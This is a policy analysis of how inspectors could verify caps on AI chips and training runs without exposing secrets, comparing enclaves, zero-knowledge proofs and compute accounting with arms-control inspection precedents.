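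Companies and public institutes have started to use enclaves with each other. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried to test a model without either side seeing the other's material. They used GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the code.

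The pilot left the model's architecture visible. Trask and colleagues also warn that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could leak proprietary information. The pilot did not protect any real secrets, because everything used in it was public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed this central milestone.

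In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organizations, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The test ran in an enclave on an H100 in Google's own cloud (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026), so the evaluators relied on the enclave to protect their prompts from Google, which ran the data center.

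Inspectors would be in a similar position, since the inspected state controls the building. But Google had little reason to attack its own cloud service to read a few test questions, whereas a government might try very hard to hide a forbidden training run. These evaluations also examined how a finished model responds to prompts, which doesn't show how large its training run was. Official interest is growing despite these limits. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between OpenMined and the US government's center for AI standards.

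### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The developer first commits to the model's weights and data, then expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them. Most of the computation in a large model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer must give a consistent reply. If the developer started from a false sum, the checker will almost certainly detect it.

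The inspecting state can check the proof on its own computers, so it has to trust the mathematics and the software but not the developer's chips. It also needs some evidence that the committed numbers describe what the chips did, so it may still need network taps.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds, but making one is slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes 803 seconds on an A100. The developers of one system say that, for a light form of fine-tuning, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues measured that system on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long.

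If proving a computation takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, the 100,000 chips from the earlier example would need about 274 years to prove everything they had computed in a 100-day training run. Random sampling greatly reduces this work. Proving 59 of the 100,000 short segments in the earlier transcript example would take 59% as much computing as the whole run, or almost six times as much as the run if the factor is 10,000 instead of 1,000. These figures may be too low, because full training updates all of a model's weights, while the fine-tuning in these tests changed only a small add-on.

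Proofs are much more practical for answers to users than for training. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. Another 100 chips could generate proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 proving chips, if the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly as it has so far. These proofs would cover only the requests that the owner had declared, and would not show that the chips did nothing else.

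Proofs for training are less advanced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls them substantially harder because training takes so long, involves randomness, and has steps that each depend on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this difficulty by proving that a finished model, whose weights stay hidden, reaches a claimed score. According to Xia and colleagues, the work needed for that proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the proof can't show whether a training run stayed under a cap on computing, because two models with the same score may have used very different amounts.

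Most current proofs also reveal the model's architecture, because the equations follow its structure. That would give a rival the number of parameters, one of the two figures that determine the size of a run. Cankaya cites a method that hides the architecture of image-recognition networks, but the method still reveals roughly how large they are.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to keep a model's architecture private during verification. The developer would commit to a secret description of the architecture before the run. During the run, the system would commit to intermediate results and record traffic between machines. The proofs would follow the chips' exact arithmetic, including its rounding, whereas earlier systems substituted whole numbers. Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept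 in about three years, with an overhead of less than 10% on the training side. They list 13 problems that researchers must solve first. Their design covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it excludes many large models.

A valid proof can establish less than it appears to. Xia and colleagues point out that a company can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof of its answers will still pass. They also found that, in a version of one prover's code, someone could change only the weights without making the proof fail. They describe this as a limitation of that code, which did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies similar gaps between what cryptographic audits assume and how people would use them.

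A run cap avoids one of these difficulties, because comparing a FLOP count with a limit requires no outside judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend partly on such a judgment, such as an expert's opinion. Those claims are harder to prove in secret, although it can be done if the expert signs each answer.

### Amodo's rack and Lucid's testbed

Amodo, an engineering firm, is one of two companies now building parts of these systems on real hardware. It is preparing a re-computation pilot on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method that checks whether the declared model produced a given answer, even when a repeat run differs slightly.

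Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test monitoring equipment by attacking it. Lucid is fitting the equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, that do ordinary work at a government-funded research institute. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The attacks include faking the chips' power readings and smuggling data through the network. The institute plans them without showing Lucid the plan, and the partners agreed in advance to publish failures as well as successes.

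The project is due to last 18 months, and neither company has announced test results. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. If it succeeds, inspectors could confirm that a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP stayed under a cap of 10^26, but they couldn't confirm this for a run of 9.5 × 10^25. Lucid says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

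Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the algorithms have advanced considerably, but that work on securing the re-computation servers, installing taps reliably and protecting the sites is not on track. The parts meant to keep secrets in are therefore the weakest. According to Amodo, nobody has begun adversarial tests of re-computation.

### Filterability

Daley calls the goal of all these designs filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if it separates the answer about compliance from everything else, and if the inspected state can verify what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. Daley does not consider a channel filterable just because inspectors promise to ignore what they see. He wants designers to state which attackers they have in mind, measure what leaks after repeated questions, and test what a rival could learn by combining the answers with other information.

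The second half of the definition separates the designs more clearly than the first.

| Design | What leaves the data center | How the inspected state can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and sealed computers | Commitments and verdicts | Compare everything sent with its own calculation |
| Jointly secured data center | Selected records | Help guard the building and compare verdicts before release |
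| Confidential computing | A signed statement | Read the statement, but not rule out data hidden in the signature |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments and proofs | Create the proof with its own software |

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as evidence that researchers can measure such leaks. The work measured and reduced them in six limited verification tasks. He adds that it does not show that leaks can be filtered out of a whole inspection system facing a hostile state, and that it can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

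Even a well-designed channel leaks a little information. If each commitment covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of commitments per day shows how busy the site is. Dummy traffic could hide this, but it would use some network capacity. An owner may also choose to label groups of commitments as file downloads or answers to users so that inspectors can choose better samples, but a rival can learn from the labels how the site divides its work.

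### Small answers and old records

Yes-or-no answers are safe only if someone limits the questions. Suppose a rival knows that a model has between 10^11 and 10^13 parameters. The rival can halve the remaining range with each question by asking whether the number is above or below a well-chosen value, and can find the number to within about 1% in nine questions.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside an enclave, reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits, but an inspector who is free to choose the next question can still narrow down a secret. The states could prevent this by writing the questions into the agreement. Under a single cap, inspectors would ask only whether each run was below it, and they would learn very little from a yes they already expected.

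The timing of the answers is harder to hide, and it could reveal when a laboratory runs experiments. Daley warns that a rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures and hiring data, and might later use better AI to learn more from stored reports. Sending fewer reports, on a fixed schedule, would reduce this risk but delay the discovery of a forbidden run.

Cankaya sees an advantage in keeping records, because better software could later expose cheating that today's checks miss. In that design the inspecting state stores only commitments, and the owner keeps the readable records. But those records contain sensitive material that the owner might otherwise delete, and spies can try to steal it for as long as it exists.

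### Exact repeats and false alarms

Re-computation works best if repeating a job gives exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so adding them in a different order can change the answer slightly. One critic of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires control over every program, library and chip setting, and that any update could break it. The critic argued that this would slow ordinary work so much that companies would move to unmonitored chips.

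Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal when a model answers users under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek designed the software for its V4 model to provide it. The owner would have to record the chip type, software versions, model weights, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these keeps changing during use.

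The critic accepted this for serving users but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. The critic also doubted that inspectors could check a sample of steps with little effort. Shavit's transcript partly answers these objections, because a repeated segment only has to match the original approximately. The developer therefore doesn't have to make every run exactly repeatable, but the tolerance leaves some room for forgery.

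False alarms are also a problem, because if honest work regularly fails the check, inspectors may start to dismiss failures, including those caused by cheating. This is most serious for rules about how people use a model, because software has to judge the purpose of each request. It matters less for a cap on large runs. In the earlier example, a forbidden run takes at least 19% of the chip time. If inspectors could check 300 random moments of chip time, about 57 would fall within that run, while a false alarm rate of 1% would add only about three false alarms. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to recognize training at those moments and an agreed procedure for deciding whether a failure was an accident.

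### If the cryptography fails

Commitments, signatures and proofs are only as secure as the cryptography behind them. The designs rely on different kinds of cryptography, so a mathematical weakness in one algorithm would not break all of them.

Xia and colleagues distinguish proofs that use elliptic curves, as much of the internet's cryptography does, from proofs that use hash functions, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. Most provers for large language models depend on elliptic curves, so a weakness in elliptic curves would put those provers at risk.

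The same weakness would not affect the taps' commitments, which use hash functions. But if an enclave signs its reports with a vulnerable algorithm, an owner might be able to fake the reports.

The consequences also depend on whether the commitments or the encryption can be broken. A state that can forge commitments can cheat from then on, but if the records still exist, the two sides can commit to them again with a stronger method. Switching to stronger encryption doesn't protect records that a rival may have copied years earlier, which it can read once it can break the old encryption. This is a reason to keep training records on the owner's premises rather than send them encrypted to a shared data center.

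## Managed access in chemical, nuclear and missile inspections

Treaty drafters use the term "managed access" for inspections in which inspectors enter a site but the inspected state limits what they can see, measure and take away. Arms control inspections have more often worked this way than by keeping inspectors away from secret records entirely, as sealed computers and cryptographic proofs would. States have far more experience with managed access than with any of the computing designs, though nobody has tried it on a training run.

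### Between free access and refusal

The model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their ordinary inspection agreements with the IAEA, sets the rule for nuclear sites. Its text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to stop knowledge useful for nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

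The rules for chemical weapons are more detailed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rules for inspecting suspected violators. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

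Managed access falls between letting inspectors enter a locked room and record whatever they find, and refusing them entry, which would leave them knowing nothing. The state might cover the equipment and let inspectors look in from the doorway, or lift part of a cover. It decides how to protect the room, but it also has to show that the room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The convention does not define how much effort is reasonable, but inspectors must report how well the state cooperated, so a state that hides too much draws suspicion.

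Older rules mostly restricted what inspectors could do with what they learned. The IAEA's 1965 inspection system already required the agency to ask for as little design information as possible and barred its staff from disclosing trade secrets. Managed access also limits what inspectors learn, which protects a state even if an inspector is a spy.

### Missiles at the factory gate

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) banned the Soviet SS-20, but a factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

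The American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk had no right to tour the production lines. They could measure vehicles big enough to hold a missile, X-ray part of a missile inside its container, and have a limited number of containers opened each year. They learned how many missiles the factory shipped and roughly how big they were, but little about how it made them. The X-ray machine caused a serious dispute in March 1990, when the Soviets moved missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans scan them because the two sides had not yet settled how the machine would operate. The governments then agreed on procedures, and the monitoring continued.

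A chip agreement could use the same approach at chip factories, where monitors would count the chips that came out without seeing how the factory made them. This would be harder than counting missiles because chips are so small. Monitors at Votkinsk could ignore cars, since no missile would fit in one, but a person could carry chips out of a factory in a bag. Gate monitoring is even less useful for training runs, because a finished model can be sent out over a network.

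### Warheads under covers

The START treaty of 1991 and its 2010 successor, New START, required inspectors to count warheads without learning their design. A single missile can carry several warheads. Inspectors chose a missile, and the crew showed them its front section with the warheads covered. The covers hid each warhead's exact shape but left the number visible. If the inspected state said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

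In 2005 the US State Department complained that some Russian warhead covers had made it hard for inspectors to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START allowed. The two governments had a standing commission for such complaints, and inspections continued. Both sides paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

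Baker judges that the strongest of these inspection systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Baker also notes that inspections on missile bases were mostly simple measurements, and that the superpowers tried these inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones.

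Much of this procedure would work for a chip count. Inspectors could choose a server, and the operator could cover everything except the serial numbers. This would let a company with its own chip design hide the chip's shape and connections.

Covers are riskier with chips than with warheads. A state gained nothing by putting a dummy warhead on a missile, because inspectors would have counted the dummy toward the limit. But a state can use a dummy chip to replace a real one it has moved elsewhere, so the operator would still have to show that the covered chips work.

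### Instruments that show only pass or fail

Inspectors would face a similar problem if states agreed to dismantle warheads, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. A radiation detector could distinguish the two, but its full reading would reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier solves this by placing a simple computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer compares the reading with criteria both sides have agreed on, shows the inspector only a green or red light, and keeps no record of the measurement.

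The inspected state has to be sure that the device does not leak the reading, while the inspecting state has to trust the green light, which is difficult if its rival built the device. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The inspected state keeps the copy that measured the warhead, in case some trace of the reading remains inside.

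Britain and Norway tested these ideas together from 2007. In their main exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a state with nuclear weapons and Britons playing inspectors from a state without them. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. The inspectors followed it through a mock dismantlement with seals and cameras, and the two countries jointly developed an information barrier to check it. The exercise showed that such a visit was workable and gave both sides practice in negotiating access. It could not show how much inspectors would have learned from a real warhead, because the cobalt source contained no secrets. It also did not settle how inspectors could know that the first object a state presents is a real weapon.

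A chip count hardly needs an information barrier, because a serial number reveals so little. A barrier seems well suited to a cap on training runs, because inspectors only need to know whether a run was above or below the limit. But a warhead detector takes one physical measurement, while a device that checked a training run would have to process the developer's records and repeat some of the computation. Researchers have struggled to build even very simple electronics that both sides can trust, and this device would need a cluster of fast chips.

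### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspected violator. The inspection can be at any site, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out. The convention's international secretariat chooses the inspectors, who may not be nationals of either the accusing or the accused state. The longest permitted schedule for an undeclared site runs as follows:

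1. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it must take them to the edge of the site. If the two sides can't agree on where that edge is, they can negotiate for another 72 hours.
4. Within 108 hours of their arrival, the inspectors must get access inside. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more.

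A state can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in, and for the first 24 hours it may not have to record which vehicles leave. The process is faster at declared sites, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours. At most kinds of declared site, the briefing before they enter can last no more than three hours.

The delay matters less for chemical weapons than it would for AI. Chemical production can leave traces in soil, drains and equipment, and inspectors may take samples along the edge of the site as soon as they arrive. A training run leaves no comparable residue, and an operator can stop it in minutes and delete the files. Chemical weapons inspectors may search goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. A saved copy of the 2.9-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 5.8 terabytes, which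 fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Chips are harder to remove, but the unrecorded 24 hours could still be long enough to take many away. If a truck holds 100 servers with eight chips each, two trucks could remove 1,600 chips in that time, provided staff could disconnect the servers quickly enough. A chip agreement would need a much shorter deadline, or cameras already installed at the exits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an accused state take various protective measures once inspectors are inside. The table gives a judgment of how some of them would work for AI.

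| Protective measure | In a chip count | In a training-run inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment | Works if serial numbers stay visible | Works for the hardware, but the sensitive evidence is in the files |
| Log off computers | Costs inspectors little, unless they need to test the chips | Removes most of what inspectors came to check |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Read only the chip's identity | Report only whether the run exceeded the cap |
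| Let inspectors choose a set number of buildings | Works if the state has spread hidden chips widely | Works for checking parts of a record, less well for finding one hidden run |
| Admit only one inspector to certain areas | Works, but slows the count | Helps little, since one expert could remember a model's design |

Letting inspectors choose only a limited number of buildings protects the rest, but it also makes undeclared chips easier to hide. Suppose a site has 20 halls and inspectors may enter five. If all the undeclared chips are in one hall, inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the chips are spread across four halls, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to about 72%. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore put all the chips in one hall, so negotiators could reasonably accept this limit only if something else, such as power readings, covered the halls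 that inspectors skipped.

The convention also limits what inspectors can take away. They must start with the least intrusive procedure they consider adequate, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The accused state sees a draft of the report within 20 days and can ask the secretariat not to circulate unrelated secrets. These rules would transfer easily to either kind of AI inspection, but inspectors would still remember what they saw.

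The accusing state may also send an observer, who sees only what the accused state allows but can talk to the accusing state's embassy throughout. That might be tolerable at a chemical plant, but letting a rival state's observer sit in while inspectors discuss a model's training records would defeat much of the purpose of using neutral inspectors.

### Practice without a real challenge

Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. British officials reported that managed access could protect secrets even at sensitive sites, and this experience helped make the idea acceptable. But the mock inspectors were on the same side as the people they inspected, so the exercises were a good way to find impractical procedures but a poor test of what a hostile expert would learn.

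No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022. The rules are therefore strong evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but not of how well managed access works when an accused state has something to hide.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of inspection requests partly to great powers that protect violators. They propose that signs of unusual computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This could work for a chip count, where the trigger might be a building drawing far more power than its declared chips need. It is harder for training runs, because a trigger sensitive enough to catch a run just over the cap would also set off inspections of many honest developers, each of which would have to reveal information to clear itself.

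### Two hours' notice at nuclear sites

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's annual inspections of declared sites had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

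A state that accepts the protocol gives the IAEA a map of each nuclear site, with a general description of every building and its use. Inspectors can then ask to see any place on the site. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already there for another inspection. They must state in the notice why they are visiting and what they plan to do. If they have found an inconsistency, they must usually let the state explain it before they ask for access.

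Inspectors may not use this access to check every declaration systematically, and what they can do depends on the location. At a location the state has never declared, they start by taking environmental samples. If the state can't let them in, it can offer a neighboring location instead. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors at the undeclared location only if the samples don't resolve the question. The state can also say in advance where it expects to need managed access, so that both sides can agree on what to cover and which routes inspectors will take before they arrive.

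Two hours' notice would work for a chip count, because an operator could hardly empty a hall in that time and could agree beforehand which screens and cables to cover. Such short notice would do little to help inspectors find a forbidden training run, which the operator could stop and erase long before they arrived. To catch one, they would need records that the operator could no longer change, such as commitments made during the run.

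The step-by-step approach to undeclared locations has no exact equivalent for data centers either. A wipe from a wall can reveal nuclear work without exposing much else. The nearest substitute at a suspected data center is probably to measure heat or power from outside, which could show that the building contained a lot of equipment but not that the equipment was AI chips.

The declarations carry over to AI more directly. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. One is the itemized list of nuclear material that each plant submits. The AI version would be a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware, which Krawec considers sound in principle but hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. The inventory would also cover memory, storage, networking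 and cooling equipment, which is more than a cap on holdings requires. Negotiators who wanted an unintrusive chip count would leave out networking equipment, because it is a clue to a site's purpose.

### Checking enrichment without seeing the centrifuge

The closest precedent for inspecting a training run comes from uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant feeds uranium gas into centrifuges, which raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make weakly enriched fuel for power stations or highly enriched uranium for bombs. Inspectors need to know which the plant is making, but the design of the centrifuges is a commercial secret and could help others make weapons material.

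In November 1980, six countries or groups with centrifuge technology and two inspection bodies, the IAEA and its European counterpart Euratom, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find a solution. They disagreed about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities, so they focused on technical measures that each could accept for its own reasons.

For the project, American engineers studied how much access inspectors would need at a centrifuge plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations, purposes and ways of operating the equipment. They judged 84 to be practicable and combined these into ten candidate strategies. The options differed mainly in how close inspectors would get to the machines:

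- Inspectors could carry radiation detectors among the centrifuges, with visits every week to every month. This would provide the most evidence and expose the most technology.
- They could install fixed detectors there and return every three to twelve months, perhaps checking the equipment remotely in between.
- Plant staff could carry sealed detectors while the inspectors stayed outside, if a separate device confirmed where each measurement took place.
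- Detectors could look in from the roof or through openings in the walls, so that inspectors would seldom or never have to enter.

The study did not establish how effective any of these would be, but it ruled out having an employee carry a video camera around for the inspectors, because the plant could misrepresent where the camera was or what it was filming. Gordon and colleagues preferred cameras in fixed positions that inspectors could verify. The same problem would arise if a data center's staff collected evidence for inspectors who never went inside.

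After two and a half years, the project chose a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors make occasional surprise visits to the centrifuge halls. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the project found this to be the best solution for commercial plants. Inspectors do most of their measuring outside the halls, where they weigh and test cylinders of uranium going in and coming out.

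Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) describe inspectors' visits to centrifuge halls in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. Inspectors make 4 to 14 visits a year and usually ask to enter within two hours of giving notice. They look for pipes or equipment that would let the operator secretly feed in or remove uranium, and for changes that would connect groups of centrifuges in series to reach a higher enrichment. They can measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. The rules also allow them to take uranium samples in the halls, but operators seldom let them.

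The inspectors look for changes in the piping by comparing the centrifuge hall with photographs from earlier visits. They do not need to examine the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of the centrifuges. Because the photographs are sensitive, they normally stay at the plant in a container that both the state and the IAEA have sealed, so that neither can open it unnoticed.

Durst and colleagues also advise designers to label the pipes and run them where inspectors can follow them from end to end. This can make new plants easier to inspect without revealing more about the machines. But they warn that an operator who conceals too much may leave the IAEA unable to reach a conclusion.

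### Pipes, cables and missing uranium

Several parts of the centrifuge arrangement would suit training runs. Inspectors could concentrate on what enters and leaves a group of chips, as they do with the pipes around the centrifuges. Designers could lay out network cables so that inspectors could trace them and check for extra connections. Sensitive records could stay on the premises under joint seal, as the proposed network taps would leave readable records with the owner. During the centrifuge visits, states also let foreigners walk past some of their most closely guarded machines, as long as the machines stayed closed.

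Highly enriched uranium gives off radiation that identifies it regardless of which centrifuge made it, but the FLOP in a training run have no such signature. The energy per operation varies so widely that a power meter is a much poorer guide to a run's size than a radiation detector is to enrichment.

Uranium also persists, so inspectors can weigh the cylinders again if the accounts look wrong. They can't go back and measure what a chip computed on a past date. Any evidence of a training run's size has to come from records made at the time, or from repeating the work with the developer's code and data. Inspectors can leave the centrifuge, the most sensitive part of a centrifuge plant, closed, but the most sensitive part of a training run includes the records they need.

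Even with these advantages, the 1983 arrangement had a serious gap. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) explains that it did not address undeclared feed. An operator could secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it to the permitted level and remove the product, while the books for the declared uranium still balanced. A hidden plant could then turn that product into bomb material with about a third of the work needed to make it from natural uranium. The IAEA was still using the same basic approach in 2009, but by then it had begun to close the gap.

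Its remedy was to have operators file declarations in an electronic "mailbox" and to send inspectors at random times to check them. A trial at a commercial plant in Gronau, Germany, showed that the method could work. Like a cryptographic commitment, the mailbox makes the operator fix its account of events before it knows whether anyone will check. A developer could file the start, end and chip allocation of each job in the same way. An undeclared training run on spare chip time is much like undeclared feed, since a developer could report its declared run accurately and still cheat.

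Measurement error can also hide diversion at large plants. Boyer and colleagues consider a big modern plant whose operator measures uranium to within 0.2%, the best accuracy that the IAEA expects. The agency sets its alarm at three times the measurement error to avoid false accusations. Over a year, that margin is about 140 kilograms of uranium-235 in the plant's enriched product, almost twice the amount that inspectors are supposed to be able to detect. An operator who diverted exactly that much would have only a 50% chance of triggering the alarm.

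Compute accounting would have the same problem with measurement error. If inspectors could account for the chip time of three million chips to within 0.2%, an alarm set at three times that error would still miss a diversion equivalent to 18,000 chips about half the time. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over five months at 40% utilisation. An error of 0.2% is also far smaller than anyone has shown for chips, and Lucid is still aiming for 10%. Counting chips avoids this problem in principle, because chips are whole objects and inspectors don't have to estimate fractions of them.

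### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to add them. The draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would still put military and commercial secrets at risk without making violations much easier to detect.

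Both objections had a basis in the technology. A fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a dangerous stock can be very small, and a laboratory can clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. To tell vaccine production from weapons production, inspectors would have needed to look closely at the cultures and processes that drug companies most want to hide. Covers that protected the process would also have hidden any violation. The American government of the time was skeptical of arms control in general, so the outcome doesn't prove that better rules were impossible.

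Training runs have much of the same problem, since permitted and forbidden runs use the same chips and similar code. But negotiators of a run cap would have an important advantage, because inspectors would be checking a number rather than judging whether an activity was peaceful, and a large run takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. A chip count avoids the problem, because a cap on holdings applies however the chips are used.

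### Who inspects in 33 treaties

The choice of inspectors also affects how much a state needs to hide through managed access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organization provided the inspectors 47.4% of the time. The analysis, which came out of a two-day research event, counts what treaties provide for, not what inspectors learned, and leaves out failures such as the biological weapons protocol.

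Under a treaty between the United States and China alone, the usual model would thus put each rival's own officials inside the other's data centers. Covers can make this acceptable when inspectors only count chips, as they did for warheads. But this would be the worst arrangement for inspecting training records, because the inspectors would work for the government best placed to use what they saw. An international team would help, but the two states would have to depart from almost every bilateral precedent or bring other countries into the treaty.

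International organizations were also eight to nine times as likely as rival states to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report from a distance. By contrast, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and other surveillance were in bilateral treaties, and so were all seven bans on concealment. Such clauses would be useful for counting chips, since two states could agree not to hide cooling equipment from satellites. This would expose little that a rival doesn't already know, but it would do almost nothing to measure a training run.

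Inspectors may also be harder to recruit than under earlier treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to judge a training record are therefore those a competing developer would most like to hire, and they would take what they remembered with them. Someone who checks serial numbers doesn't need such rare skills and would have much less information to sell.

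## Military and intelligence computing on inspected chips

Owners of chemical and centrifuge plants have found ways to let inspectors in while protecting their secrets. But armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to let foreigners near the chips that run their secret work, whether the inspectors came to check a cap on chips or a cap on training runs. In the United States, some of those chips now run frontier models from the same companies that supply them to the public.

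### Frontier models on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Level 6 is for information classified up to secret and Level 7 is for more sensitive work, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The agreements followed a dispute with Anthropic over ethical limits on AI in warfare and surveillance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

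Classified systems were already using frontier models by then. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that the move from Anthropic's models to other companies' was about 90% complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

So far this work has mostly involved querying finished models, but it may soon include training. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, after tests with unclassified data. The training would take place in a data center cleared for secret government work, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

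The Pentagon has not said how many chips its classified AI uses. It does publish usage figures for GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, which more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used in its first five months.

Much less is public about China. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, saying they helped build supercomputers for military users. National centers also serve civilian scientists, so open and secret work may share machines there. But the US accusation came from a rival government and concerned supercomputers in general, so it doesn't show where China's armed forces run frontier AI models today.

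### Whose work shares the chips

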